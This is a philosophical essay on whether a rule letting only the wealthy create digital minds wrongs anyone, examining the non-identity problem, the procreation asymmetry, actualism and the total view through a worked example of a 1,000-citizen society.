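# Who is wronged when only the wealthy may create new minds

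## What is a wealth test for creating minds, and what would it be to be wronged by one?

A wealth test for creating minds is a rule under which only people with enough money may bring a new mind into existence. The idea belongs to the ethics of digital minds, which are minds that run on computers and have interests that matter for their own sake, roughly as the interests of a person or an animal do. Because software is easy to copy, anyone who could make one such mind could probably make thousands. Some philosophers have therefore suggested an endowment requirement, under which a creator must first set aside enough resources to meet the new mind's needs. This works as a wealth test because it excludes anyone who cannot raise the money. Many people will feel that this is unfair, but it is hard to identify an individual whom the rule treats unfairly.

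Digital minds "remain, for now, largely hypothetical", according to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026). Shiller counts systems that show outward marks of a mind, such as stable goals and a personality, and estimates that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts using a stricter definition, which requires the capacity for subjective experience. The median expert gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that they exist by 2030 and a 50% chance that they exist by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who already thought the subject important. The argument about wealth tests assumes that such minds are possible.

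### Why anyone would restrict creation

Human reproduction is slow, and a good deal of law quietly depends on that. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ask what we would do if it were fast. Suppose people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Some of them would make enormous numbers of children whom they could not support, and any social welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that societies would respond by limiting the rate at which people may reproduce. They mention two forms that the limit could take. Prospective parents might have to post a bond, large enough to meet their offspring's needs, before creating them. Or the state might allocate reproductive permits by quota. If such limits would be acceptable for humans with a reactor, they reason, analogous limits may be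 acceptable for digital minds that can copy themselves. (They add that someone who could spawn voting clones might have to share one vote with them.)

They offer the bond and the quota as possibilities, do not choose between them, and do not ask what the bond would mean for people too poor to post it.

Unlike a baby from the reactor, a copied mind arrives grown up and can work at once, so it may not need a parent's money. But if copying continues until wages only just cover the cost of running another machine, those wages may be too low for humans to live on, and all the copies may have a claim on whatever the state pays out. Shulman and Bostrom consider what this would mean for a universal basic income. An equal stipend for every mind would fall below what keeps a human alive. If the state instead spent each unit of money where it did the most good, it would buy a year of life for a digital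 mind before it bought a day for a human.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects a step in this argument. Many countries pay disability benefits to people with greater needs, and few people call that discrimination against everyone else, so a state could pay humans more without treating digital minds unjustly. That seems right. But although this protects each human's share, the budget must still cover a population with no natural maximum, so there is still a case for some limit on numbers.

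Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add two further reasons to regulate the reproduction of AI systems. Firms and states may lack the sympathies of ordinary parents, and may create minds whose lives are not adequately good. And anyone who can mass-produce reliable supporters of a cause can outnumber the other voters. An endowment requirement works well for protecting the welfare budget, since a mind with its own money doesn't need state support. It does less to prevent bad lives, because money will not help a mind whose makeup makes it miserable, and it does nothing to stop a billionaire from creating a majority of voters. Bostrom and Shulman offered their propositions "very tentatively", and thought in 2023 that a call for government regulation would be premature.

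The endowment requirement also has a root in parental duty. Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, holds that procreators have a responsibility to make fair provision for their progeny. The blog post *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* adds that the law may rightly step in when parents neglect their children's basic needs, and that developers are more likely to neglect theirs, because they have no biological drive to care for them and perhaps don't even realise that they have made something that matters. But the law usually pursues parents for support after the birth and requires no deposit. An endowment requirement moves enforcement to before creation, which turns a duty on every creator into a bar on the poor ones. The excuse for this is speed, since nobody could collect support afterwards from a person who had made a million dependants over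 a weekend.

Other restrictions would affect people differently. The same post points out that digital minds will be cheap to copy but not necessarily cheap to protect, so a state that intends to protect them can take on only so many. That supports a quota more than a bond, since a bond limits the population only to what the rich can afford. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) proposes minimum standards for the minds people may make, such as requiring that a sentient mind be able to express its interests and refuse tasks for good reasons. Such standards would exclude people for being poor only if meeting them were expensive.

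### Three rules for a thousand citizens

In a hypothetical society of 1,000 citizens, ten hold 12,000 units of wealth each and the other 990 hold 50 each. Endowing one digital mind costs 100 units.

Under the wealth test, a citizen may create as many minds as she can endow. The 990 cannot afford even one. Suppose each of the ten creates 100 minds and endows each mind with 100 units. Each creator spends 10,000 units and has 2,000 left, and together they create 1,000 new minds.

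The equal-permit rule combines a quota with a tax. Every citizen may create one mind, and a levy of 10,000 units on each of the ten raises 100,000 units, exactly enough for 1,000 endowments. Without the levy, the permits would do little for the 990, who each have only half the price of an endowment. Once every citizen has used the permit, there are again 1,000 new minds with 100 units each, the ten again have 2,000 each, and everyone else still has 50.

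The remaining rule is free creation, under which anyone may create minds without endowing them. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, considers how this might work for "uploads", computer copies of human brains. He imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is deciding whether to allow a copy of herself. She might agree if the copy's wages, plus interest on some initial endowment, would pay for a life worth living. If wages are high enough, the endowment can even be negative, so the copy starts out in debt for its own hardware and is still glad to exist. Lawyers who reason like this keep copying themselves until wages fall to the lowest that any of them will accept. Hanson expects that most uploads would by then value life even when it is hard or short, and he thinks that politicians who feel forced to act would do better to tax copies than to forbid them. Some of that contentment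 is a product of selection, since the people who multiply are the ones willing to live that way, so it is weaker evidence of a good life than it looks. For the example, suppose that free creation yields 4,000 minds with no endowment, that their lives are poor but worth living, and that the citizens pay nothing.

| | Wealth test | Equal-permit rule | Free creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates | the ten richest | all 1,000 citizens | anyone |
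| New minds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Each new mind starts with | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Each of the ten keeps | 2,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Each of the 990 keeps | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The wealth test and the equal-permit rule produce the same totals. Under either rule, a thousand new minds make up half of a population of 2,000. The outcomes differ only in who creates the minds, which minds exist, and whom those minds may side with. Ten makers would probably not create the same thousand minds that a thousand makers would, and a maker can shape what a mind wants. Under the wealth test, half the population would owe its existence, and perhaps its loyalties, to ten people.

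The ten pay by choice under the wealth test and by compulsion under the levy, and someone who thinks the levy unjust will object on their behalf. If we set aside that objection, which is about taxation, and the totals are equal, an objection to the wealth test cannot rest on anybody's poverty or on the number of minds.

### Harming, wronging, and what is bad for nobody

Harming someone means making her worse off, while wronging her means failing in a duty owed to her, which gives her a complaint of her own. A single act often does both, but either can happen alone. A baker who opens a better shop across the street from an existing bakery harms its owner but does not wrong him, because nobody owes him his customers.

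Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, takes a case from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein as an example of a wrong without a harm. While you are out, a stranger lets himself into your house without damaging the lock, puts on clean pyjamas and a hairnet, and naps in your bed. He leaves no trace and you are no worse off, but he has still wronged you. Healey uses this against the "injury hypothesis", the idea that an act wrongs you because it goes against some interest of yours. He proposes instead that your interests help determine what you may expect of others. Because of your interest in privacy, you could reasonably reject a principle that let strangers use your bed, so you may expect them to stay out of it. A stranger who breaks that expectation wrongs you, whether or not he sets back any of your interests by doing so.

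The choice between these accounts affects who can complain about a wealth test. Some of the 990 surely never wanted to create a mind. On the injury hypothesis, it is hard to see how the test could wrong them, since it blocks nothing they were going to do. On Healey's account, they might have the same complaint as those who did want to create one, if people in their position could reasonably reject a principle that reserves creation for the rich.

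Some acts seem bad although they are bad for nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A community uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. People live slightly better for two centuries, and after that life is much worse. But conservation would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so the people who live after the decline would never have existed. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off (philosophers call this the non-identity problem). It still looks like a bad choice. If it is, the reason against it is impersonal, meaning that it does not depend on the alternative being better for any particular individual.

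### Four possible victims

Four groups might have a complaint against the wealth test. The first is the 990 citizens who may not create minds. The second is the minds that nobody makes because of the rule. Each of the 990 would have made one under the equal-permit rule, and free creation would have produced 4,000. The third is the 1,000 minds that the ten do make, who start life with adequate means and a very rich maker. The fourth is the existing citizens as voters, since each of their votes counts for less if the new minds vote too. The 990 belong to both the first and fourth groups, but their two complaints are separate, because a citizen who doesn't want to create a mind may still care a great deal about being outvoted.

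On a person-affecting view, an act is bad only if it is bad for some particular individual, and wrong only if it wrongs one. In Parfit's phrase, "what is bad must be bad for someone". Anyone who holds this view must find a victim among the four or drop the objection. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that many people would accept the view in its strict form because, for much the same reason as in Parfit's case, it would leave us with no moral reason to spare future generations from climate change.

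Giving up the person-affecting view is not enough to show that the wealth test is wrong. The best-known impersonal theory, total utilitarianism, ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. If a mind with 100 units fares equally well whoever made it, the theory ranks the wealth test and the equal-permit rule equally. Free creation may rank above both. It produces four times as many new minds, so, counting only those minds, it ranks higher if a poor mind's life contains more than a quarter of the wellbeing of an endowed one. A critic who prefers equal permits and can find no victim therefore needs an impersonal reason that is not about totals, and the obvious place to look is the makeup of the new population.

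The critique on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the claim that making happy people is morally neutral with the claim that an act can be good only if it makes somebody better off. A person can take a position in between by keeping the first claim and rejecting the second, and so condemn Parfit's community. She would see no loss in the absence of the 3,000 extra minds that free creation would have added, but she could still think it matters which thousand minds come to exist.

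## Can minds that are never created be wronged?

Under the equal-permit rule, each of the 990 poorer citizens would make one mind. Under the wealth test, none of them can. There is a short argument that this does not wrong the 990 missing minds, though some people will feel that they are the real losers. To wrong someone is to fail in a duty to that individual, so the individual must exist at some time. A mind that nobody ever creates does not exist at any time, so nobody can wrong it.

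Roberts and Wasserman write in *Harming Future Persons* that few of us believe we can wrong "those whom we leave out of existence altogether". In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a button that would create a person named Eve, who would have sixty years of happiness and no suffering, without making anyone else better or worse off. If you don't press it, Eve never exists, so there is no point of view from which you have let her down and, as Pummer puts it, there are no "ghostly" complaints.

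Another of his buttons would create Zeke, whose life would be miserable. Before you press it, Zeke is merely possible, like Eve. But pressing it would make him actual and give him grounds for complaint, so his misery counts against pressing. Merely possible people can therefore matter to a decision even if they have no complaint if they are never created.

### Existing at some time

The words "at some time" are meant to protect future people. Someone who buries a bomb that will go off under a school in a hundred years wrongs the children it kills, although none of them is alive today. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, similarly argues that the name "Hiram Jones" refers to Jones whenever he lives, but refers to nobody if he never lives. He therefore thinks Churchill's mother could sensibly ask whether she ought to spank Winston, but could not sensibly have asked, before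 conceiving him, whether she ought to give birth to Winston.

Digital minds complicate this a little. A programmer could finish the design of a mind, save it as a file, call it Hiram and never run it. The name would then refer to something. But it would refer to a file that has never felt or wanted anything, and it is hard to see how leaving it unopened could wrong it. (A mind that has run for an hour before its owner pauses it forever is another matter. It has existed, and it may have a serious complaint.)

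One could also claim that uncreated minds do exist at some time. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that whatever exists does so necessarily, which implies that the child you might have had exists, but not as a concrete thing. Spencer suggests in a footnote to *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission* that people who agree with Williamson should replace talk of existence with talk of "chunkiness". The same replacement works here. A mind that is never chunky has no experiences and no interests. Even on Healey's account, under which an act can wrong you without setting back your interests, you may expect things of other people only because you have interests.

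### Making people happy

Narveson wrote his 1967 paper to answer the common objection that utilitarians must have as many children as possible, so long as the children would be happy. His answer later became a slogan, which Shulman and Bostrom quote as "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people".

Narveson begins with an argument he considers a trick. Suppose the average happiness of a population is 1, and a couple could have a child whose happiness would be 2. The child would raise the average, so it looks as if the couple would increase the general happiness. Narveson compares them to the king of an imaginary country, Fervia, who promises his subjects a great increase in the happiness of the Fervians and plans to achieve it by annexing a city of extremely happy Martians. The average will go up, but no Fervian who heard the promise will be any happier. A government would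 be using the same trick if it created many cheerful minds in its data centres and then announced a rise in national happiness.

Narveson argues that being born doesn't make a child happier, because the child had no earlier level of happiness to compare with. The birth therefore doesn't directly increase anyone's happiness, and for Narveson a moral reason must rest on a change in someone's happiness.

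The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart asked people to choose between a universe of one million happy beings and a universe of two million, all equally happy. Smart preferred the larger one, but admitted he did not know how to argue with anyone who felt otherwise. Narveson thinks Smart had no argument because population size is a matter of taste. If we had a duty to increase the population, he says, we would have a duty to create more duties for ourselves. We ought to keep our promises, but nobody thinks we ought to make as many promises as possible so that we can keep them.

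This won't persuade Smart, who can deny that every moral reason depends on making somebody happier than they were. Narveson himself later concedes, in *Population and Having Children Now*, that the existence of people who lead good lives is normally a good thing, and that this is some reason to produce them. He still denies that creating people benefits them, because there isn't any "one" on whom to confer life. And he thinks that nobody may compel people to have children, or prevent them, unless their choice would be bad for actual people.

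Narveson thought, in his 1967 paper, that parents have no right to produce a child who would be a burden on the public, and that the public may forbid them to. He would probably have accepted an endowment requirement for the same reason, and would have thought that the minds it prevents have no complaint. The slogan has sometimes made him sound indifferent to how many people there are, but he did support this limit on births.

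### The Golden Rule

R. M. Hare took the opposite side in *Possible People* (1988). The main practical thesis of his collection *Essays on Bioethics* (1993) is that we can harm possible people by preventing them from coming into existence.

The thesis comes from Hare's general theory of moral judgement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains with a case about debt. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison debtors. If B thinks he ought to imprison A, he commits himself to a principle that would let C imprison B, and he is unlikely to want that. Hare thinks the reasoning works even if B has no debts, because a moral principle covers possible situations as well as actual ones. B must therefore give everyone's preferences the weight he would give them if they were his own.

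In a 1975 article on abortion, Hare applied the same reasoning to having children. We are glad that our parents had us, so by the Golden Rule we ought, other things being equal, to do the same for others who would have lives like ours. If this is right, a digital mind that is glad somebody made it has a reason to make more minds like itself.

But the debtor minds going to prison, whereas someone who is never born can't mind never being born. Someone who holds that only actual people count, and applies this to every case, including her own, must accept that her parents would have wronged nobody by not having her. She can accept that calmly, since she would not have been there to mind. Hare allows that I can consider what to prescribe for the situation in which I am a stove or a mountain, but he thinks it idle to do so, because I can't care what happens to me if I become one. Considering what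 to prescribe for the situation in which I never exist seems idle in the same way.

Hare could answer that we should consider the case in which the person exists and is glad of it. But that gladness belongs to an actual person. It may show that existing is good for her, but not that anyone would have lost something if she had never existed. His thesis also implies that a couple in an uncrowded world who prefer to stay childless harm the child they might have had, which few people will believe.

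### Whether existing can be better than never existing

Even so, many people feel that it was better for them to be born. Philosophers disagree about whether this can be literally true. Spencer sets out the dispute as a clash between plausible claims, which we can apply to an imaginary happy digital mind called Ada:

- Existing is better for Ada than never existing.
- If existing is better for Ada than never existing, then, if she had never existed, it would still have been true that existing was better for her.
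- Nothing can be better or worse for someone who doesn't exist.

These cannot all be true. John Broome, Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit accept the claim about what would still have been true, so they cannot say that existing is better for Ada. Nils Holtug rejects that claim, as do Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz in a joint paper. Spencer also rejects it, and defends doing so by comparing what is better for a person with what the person prefers. A miserable person may prefer a world in which he never exists, and this preference makes sense even though he has no preferences in that world. In the same way, Spencer argues, one world may serve a person's actual interests better than another, even if the person doesn't exist in the other.

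Spencer's comparison seems sound. Anyone who thinks being better off always means having more welfare will still object to it, because a person who never exists has no level of welfare, not even zero. Arrhenius, Rabinowicz and Spencer reply that what matters is how well each world serves the interests Ada actually has.

The uncreated don't have much at stake in this dispute. On Spencer's account, the claim that existing is better for Ada is true only in worlds where she exists. Ada can be glad that somebody made her and count it as a benefit, but if nobody had made her, there would have been no Ada for whom this was a loss. Creation would therefore be a benefit that nobody is worse off for missing, whereas if I refuse you money that you need, I leave you worse off than you would have been.

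The dispute does matter to people who hold a person-affecting view. If creating Ada benefits her, the principle that we should benefit people as much as possible gives us a reason to create her and a great many others. *On Doing the Best for Our Children* warns that without a contestable assumption the person-affecting approach "may itself lead to the Total View", the view that an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains.

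### The procreation asymmetry

If you knew that a mind you could make would be in constant misery, you would have a strong reason not to make it, but knowing that it would be happy doesn't alone seem to oblige you to make it. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry. McMahan, who named it in 1981, states it as the view that we have a strong moral reason not to create a life that would be worse than no life at all, but no reason, or only a weak one, to create a life because it would be worth living. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick, 2014) defends the version on which we have no such reason at all.

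The asymmetry fits the idea that uncreated minds have no complaints, but it needs explaining, because it is odd that the misery in a possible life should count when the joy does not. One attempted explanation is moral actualism, the view that only the interests of people who actually exist (now or later) affect whether an act is right. Bax (2023), in *What is Moral Actualism?*, illustrates its appeal with the example of Kalani, who takes a job in New York and puts off having a child. Her neighbour protests that this was bad for the baby she would otherwise have had, and an actualist can reply that there is no such baby.

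Spencer applies the view to a choice between creating a happy person, Joy, and creating nobody. If we don't create Joy, our choice is worse for no actual person, so we have done nothing wrong. If we do create her, she is actual and better off, so we ought to have created her. We can never violate the obligation to create Joy, because we have it only if we create her. Spencer finds that this matches how we would look back on the choice. We would be glad to have created Joy, but if we hadn't, regret would be inappropriate.

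Under actualism, if we don't create a miserable person, her interests don't count because she isn't actual, so creating her would have been permissible. But if we had created her, doing so would have been wrong. Caspar Hare (not R. M. Hare) uses problems like this one to argue against actualism in *Voices from Another World* (2007).

As Bax retells his main example, a woman named Kate has to create either Jack or Jane, each of whom would be relentlessly miserable and would prefer never to exist. Suppose she creates Jack. Jane never exists, so for an actualist her interests don't count, and Kate herself doesn't care which of them she creates. It would have been better for Jack if Kate had created Jane, so she ought to have created Jane. But if she had created Jane, the same reasoning shows that she ought to have created Jack. Whatever she does, she ought to have done the other thing. An actualist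 can't avoid this by saying that the options are equally bad and that Kate may choose either, because that would count Jane's misery as a reason against creating her even though she will never exist.

Bax answers that only people who exist at the time of the choice should count. Kate then has no obligation to either Jack or Jane, and may choose as she likes. This removes the contradiction, but it seems to me to give up too much, because burying the bomb under the school would then wrong nobody at the time. Bax thinks that we can still condemn such acts by appealing to general moral standards held by people alive now.

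Spencer proposes a smaller change, which keeps actualism but rules out acts that are permissible only so long as nobody does them. If creating a miserable person would be wrong once we had done it, then it is wrong whether or not we do it. That restores the strong objection to making miserable minds. It also seems to leave Kate with two wrong options, and Spencer, discussing a similar case, is open to the idea that some choices offer only wrong options.

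Caspar Hare concludes that actualism is false. His website summary of the paper says we should sometimes ask how things would have gone for whoever would have filled someone's place, even if that individual never exists. A woman who waits two months to conceive, so that her child will be healthy, does better by "her child", whichever child that turns out to be. This gives us a reason to care about people who never exist, but only when somebody fills the position either way. Under the wealth test, nobody fills the position of "the mind that citizen 500 makes", so nobody is badly off in it. Every new mind starts with 100 units under both the wealth test and the equal-permit rule.

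Frick explains the asymmetry differently. He argues that our reasons to give people good lives depend on those people existing, much as our reasons to keep promises depend on our having made them. I breach the duty to keep promises only if I make a promise and break it, so I respect it whether I keep my promises or make none. Likewise, a programmer who makes a happy mind or no mind has done all they should, while one who makes a miserable mind has not. Narveson had made the logical point in 1967 that you can fulfil a duty to make people happy when there are no people, but can infringe it only if somebody exists.

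The comparison with promises illustrates the asymmetry but does little to prove it, because the two cases are not equally settled. We agree that there is no point in making more promises just to keep them, but Smart and Narveson disagreed about whether there is a point in creating more good lives.

The asymmetry also has an uncomfortable consequence when the numbers are large. Suppose that one in every hundred new minds turns out miserable despite its maker's best efforts. Free creation would then produce 40 miserable minds, and either of the limited rules would produce ten. If the happy minds don't count in favor of creation, the best number to create is zero. Taken to its extreme, this reasoning approaches the position that Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, calls antinatalism, on which human extinction is better than survival even if the additional people would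 have been happy. Shulman and Bostrom mention a milder version, on which we need not fill the future with happy minds but must create enough to offset the miserable ones. Happy minds have no claim to exist on either version.

### If the uncreated did have complaints

Even if all this is mistaken and minds do have a complaint when nobody creates them, the complaint would not be about wealth. If the 4,000 minds that free creation would produce include every mind that anyone would make under the other rules, then the wealth test and the equal-permit rule each leave out 3,000 of them.

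The two rules leave out different minds. If the one mind that each of the ten makes with a permit is among the hundred he would make under the wealth test, then ten minds exist under both rules, 990 exist only under the wealth test, and 990 exist only under equal permits. Each group of 990 could complain about the rule that excludes it, and since every mind would start with the same endowment, their complaints are presumably equally strong. R. M. Hare weighed the interests of both possible children when a couple could have only one of them, and his method produces a tie here.

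Under free creation, all 4,000 minds are created, though with a poorer start. So if uncreated minds have complaints, those complaints apply to any limit on numbers, including one that treats every citizen alike.

If the wealth test insults anyone, it insults the citizen who wanted to create the mind. A critic might say that the reason for the exclusion matters, and that it sounds worse for a mind not to exist because its maker was poor than because its maker had already used her permit. We would object if a school turned a child away because her parents were poor. But that child is refused something she needs and can feel the insult, while an uncreated mind has no needs yet and no standing for anyone to lower.

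### A lottery for existence

When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, drawing lots is a fair way to choose between them. If possible minds had equal claims to exist, and a society could support only 1,000 of them, perhaps it should draw lots too.

A lottery would first need a rule for which minds to enter. Possible minds include every variation on every design, so a draw among all of them would give each one practically no chance and would mostly select minds that nobody wanted to make. *Mistakes with nonexistent people*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a sensible restriction, which is that people who won't exist under any of our choices are of no importance. The lottery would then include only the minds that somebody would make under the wealth test or the equal-permit rule. The ten rich citizens would make 1,000 of these in total and the other 990 citizens would make one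 each, so there would be 1,990 candidates for 1,000 places. Each would have a chance of just over one half.

Compared with this, the wealth test is plainly unfair to candidates, since the rich citizens' candidates are certain to exist and the others have no chance. But the equal-permit rule is also unfair to candidates, even though it treats citizens equally. A poor citizen's only candidate is certain to exist, while a rich citizen must pick one of a hundred, so if he picks at random, each of his candidates has a 1% chance.

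The lottery would also do little to reduce the influence of the rich. On average, the ten would have designed about half of the winning minds, and they could raise that share by designing more, since every design is a ticket.

A lottery over which minds to create also cannot be fair to the minds that lose, because they never exist and so never receive anything, including a chance. A patient who loses a lottery for a kidney had a real chance of getting it, and the hospital can tell her so. A lottery among citizens for the right to create minds is different, because its losers all exist.

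### The total view

Someone can accept all this and still think it would be a great pity if happy minds never existed. In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer imagines pushing a button that would create billions of happy people on several Eden-like planets. Their descendants would go on to create more happy people. He thinks Narveson is wrong and that we would have significant reason to push the button because it would make the world better.

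The total view is the simplest theory on which this is true. It holds that failing to create a mind is a mistake whenever creating it would increase total welfare, so free creation can outrank both limited rules. It also implies that 100,000 lives with slightly more than one unit of wellbeing each are better than 1,000 endowed lives with 100 units each. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion, and many philosophers regard it as a reason to reject the total view.

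The total view also counts against the equal-permit rule. After minds have been created under either limited rule, the ten still hold 20,000 units and the other 990 hold 49,500, enough to endow another 695 minds. If those minds would gain more from the money than the citizens would lose, then on the total view the citizens ought to give it up. Shulman and Bostrom expect that some digital minds could be far better than humans at turning resources into wellbeing, which for a simple utilitarian could mean that humans should give up everything. They prefer a compromise. If 99.99% of resources went to such minds and 0.01% to humans, the outcome would be almost as good as possible on the total view, and humans could still be astronomically rich.

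None of this favours equal permits over the wealth test, since the two rules have the same totals. Other kinds of utilitarianism would not favour either rule, because they all judge by total wellbeing when the number of people is fixed, as the textbook chapter *Population Ethics* explains.

The total view doesn't identify a victim either. *Against Person Affecting Views* (2009), a blog post, defends the principle that a reason which actually exists must be a reason on behalf of something that actually exists. If the welfare of merely possible people gives us a reason to create them, it can't be a reason on their behalf, because they don't exist. The post concludes that it must be a reason on behalf of something larger, such as "the world". Whether or not we think of the world as a beneficiary, if a society makes 1,000 minds when it could have made 4,000 with good lives, the outcome is worse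 on the total view than it could have been, but the society has wronged no one.

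## Are the minds created under a wealth test wronged?

The minds that the ten rich citizens create exist, so unlike uncreated minds, they can have complaints. It is less clear what they would complain about. Each starts with the same 100 units it would have under equal permits, and most of them would never have lived under equal permits.

Suppose that Ada, the happy digital mind, is one of these thousand, and that her maker is a rich citizen named Victor.

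### The 14-year-old girl

In "The Non-Identity Problem," from *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a girl who chooses to have a child at 14. Because she is so young, she gives him a bad start in life. This affects him throughout his life, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start.

Anyone trying to talk her out of it would probably say that waiting would be better for her child. But each of us grew from one particular egg and one particular sperm. Parfit claims that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of the time when they did, you would never have existed. (He quotes a woman who likes to speculate about who we would have been if our parents had married other people. The answer, he says, is "No one".) So waiting would not have been better for this child. What, then,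 is the objection to the girl's decision? In terms of wronging, the argument runs:

1. If the girl had waited, this child would never have existed.
2. His life is worth living, so it is not worse for him than never existing.
3. Therefore, her decision was not worse for him than waiting would have been.
4. An act wrongs someone only if it is worse for that person than some alternative.
5. Therefore, her decision did not wrong him.

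Premise 2 holds whether or not existing can benefit anyone. If it can, the girl benefited her son, and if it can't, she still did nothing that was worse for him.

Parfit still thinks it would have been better if she had waited. He suggests explaining this with the principle that, if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. That is an impersonal reason, so it gives the son no complaint. Parfit adds that if he were the son, he could agree that waiting would have been better and still not regret that his mother had him.

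### Victor's defence

Victor makes a hundred minds under the wealth test and would make only one under equal permits. If he picked that one at random from the hundred, Ada would have had a 99% chance of never existing. She has a life worth living and an endowment that meets her needs, so the argument applies to her and implies that Victor did not wrong her.

The conclusion is much easier to accept here than in the girl's case. We feel sure that something went wrong when the girl had her son, but it is hard to explain what. Ada didn't get a bad start. The wealth test is also no worse than the equal-permit rule under Parfit's principle about outcomes, because each produces a thousand minds with 100 units apiece.

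Free creation is the only alternative to the wealth test under which Ada would certainly have existed, assuming as before that its 4,000 minds include everyone the other rules would produce. But she would have started with nothing. So if Ada compares the rules only by how they treat her, she should prefer the wealth test.

The few minds that Victor and his nine peers would have made under either rule can compare the two rules directly. They would have the same maker and the same 100 units under both, and the only obvious difference is whether they have 99 siblings.

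### Rights and the wrong passenger

Philosophers who believe that the girl wrongs her son usually reject premise 4 and try to show how an act can wrong someone without leaving him worse off. In James Woodward's example, as recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard. The agent accidentally saved Smith's life but still wronged him, because racial discrimination is unfair and stigmatizing whatever else it leads to.

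Woodward's approach handles a case from Gregory Kavka well. A couple contracts to conceive a child and hand him over at birth to a rich man, as a slave, in return for $50,000. Without the contract they would almost certainly have had a different child or none. If the slave's life is worth living, premises 1 to 4 imply that the couple did not wrong him, which is very hard to believe. Woodward can say that they violated his right not to be a slave.

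But it is unclear which of Ada's rights the wealth test violates. If discrimination by wealth is wrong in the way the agent's discrimination is, its victims are the citizens who cannot pay. Ada is more like a passenger who got a seat because the agent turned Smith away (on a plane that lands safely). She has gained from an injustice, if it is one, and that might trouble her, but it doesn't make her its victim. If Victor owned her, she would have a grave complaint about being owned, but so would a mind whose owner was poor.

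### Gold bars and bad states

Seana Shiffrin argues instead that an act can harm you even if it leaves you better off overall. If a gold bar falls from the sky and hits you on the head, it harms you, even though you now own a gold bar. Elizabeth Harman similarly holds that an act harms someone if it causes them to be in a bad state, such as pain or disability, whether or not they could have been in a better one. On these accounts, the girl may harm her son by giving him a bad start.

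Ada has enough money and no disability. She will still suffer, as everyone does, so perhaps Victor harms her by creating her, on Harman's account. But a mind that a poor citizen created with a permit would suffer ordinary misfortunes too. This complaint applies to creating anyone, so it gives no reason to prefer one rule to another.

To avoid condemning every parent, some philosophers count the harm only when a life falls below a certain level. Bonnie Steinbock's level is a "decent minimum", a reasonable promise of the things that make lives good, such as learning and relationships. Michael Tooley's is the average wellbeing that people can expect. An endowment requirement is meant to lift new minds above some such level. So the theories that give the girl's son a complaint give Ada none, and they support the rule she might have wanted to complain about. They would instead help minds that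 are brought into the world with nothing when anyone may create them.

### What a maker owes

David Velleman thinks children have a right to be born into good enough circumstances, and that being born to a 14-year-old mother doesn't meet that standard. A child doesn't waive this right by later saying he is glad to have been born. Velleman sees life as a predicament, and thinks people who put someone into it must equip him for it.

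Under this standard, Victor owes Ada more than a deposit. The 100 units will pay for her computing, but she may also need somebody to notice when she is lonely or confused. If Victor divides an hour a day among his hundred new minds, each gets 36 seconds. Rosa, a poor citizen with a single permit, could give her one mind the whole hour. A mind that starts life as a competent adult may not care, but one that needs raising would have a complaint against Victor for taking on more dependants than he could look after. The wealth test makes this complaint possible because it sets no limit on numbers except the price.

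Ada still can't say that she would have had more of Victor's time under equal permits, because she would probably not have existed. She has to say that he owed her more than he gave, whatever the alternative was. The philosopher Rahul Kumar defends such complaints using contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. On his view, parents have duties to whoever turns out to be their child, and the child can complain if they break those duties, even if he would not have existed otherwise. This is close to Healey's idea that you can wrong someone by failing to do what she is entitled to expect of you.

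Rights like these may imply wrongs where there are none. The Stanford entry describes an enslaved couple who cannot escape and who have a child, knowing that the child will be a slave. If being born a slave violates the child's rights, his parents seem to have wronged him, and many people will reject that conclusion. Free creation raises the same difficulty. On Velleman's account, a poor citizen who made a mind that she couldn't endow would wrong it, even if it was happy and she gave it everything she had. If this is too harsh, we need some other reason to stop her from creating it, such as the cost to the public.

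### Accepting the conclusion

David Heyd accepts the conclusion. He holds that an act cannot harm a person whose existence depends on it, because that person has no moral status relative to the act. Acts that seem wrong may still be wrong because of what they do to other people. Someone who buries broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child may well harm a neighbour's child, even if she does not harm her own. David Boonin has defended the conclusion at book length for lives worth living.

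According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers find this unacceptable because it would also excuse the couple who sold their son. They more often give up the principle that a wrong act must make things worse for someone. The objection doesn't apply to Ada as I have described her so far, because she has a good life and enough money and is nobody's property. A person could reject Heyd's view because of the slave child and still agree with him that Ada has nothing to complain about.

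### One design, two makers

Premise 1 depends on facts about human reproduction. Eggs and sperm do not last long, so a couple cannot normally have the same child ten years later. Freezing has begun to change this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 14-year-old could in theory freeze an embryo and have the same child when she is older.

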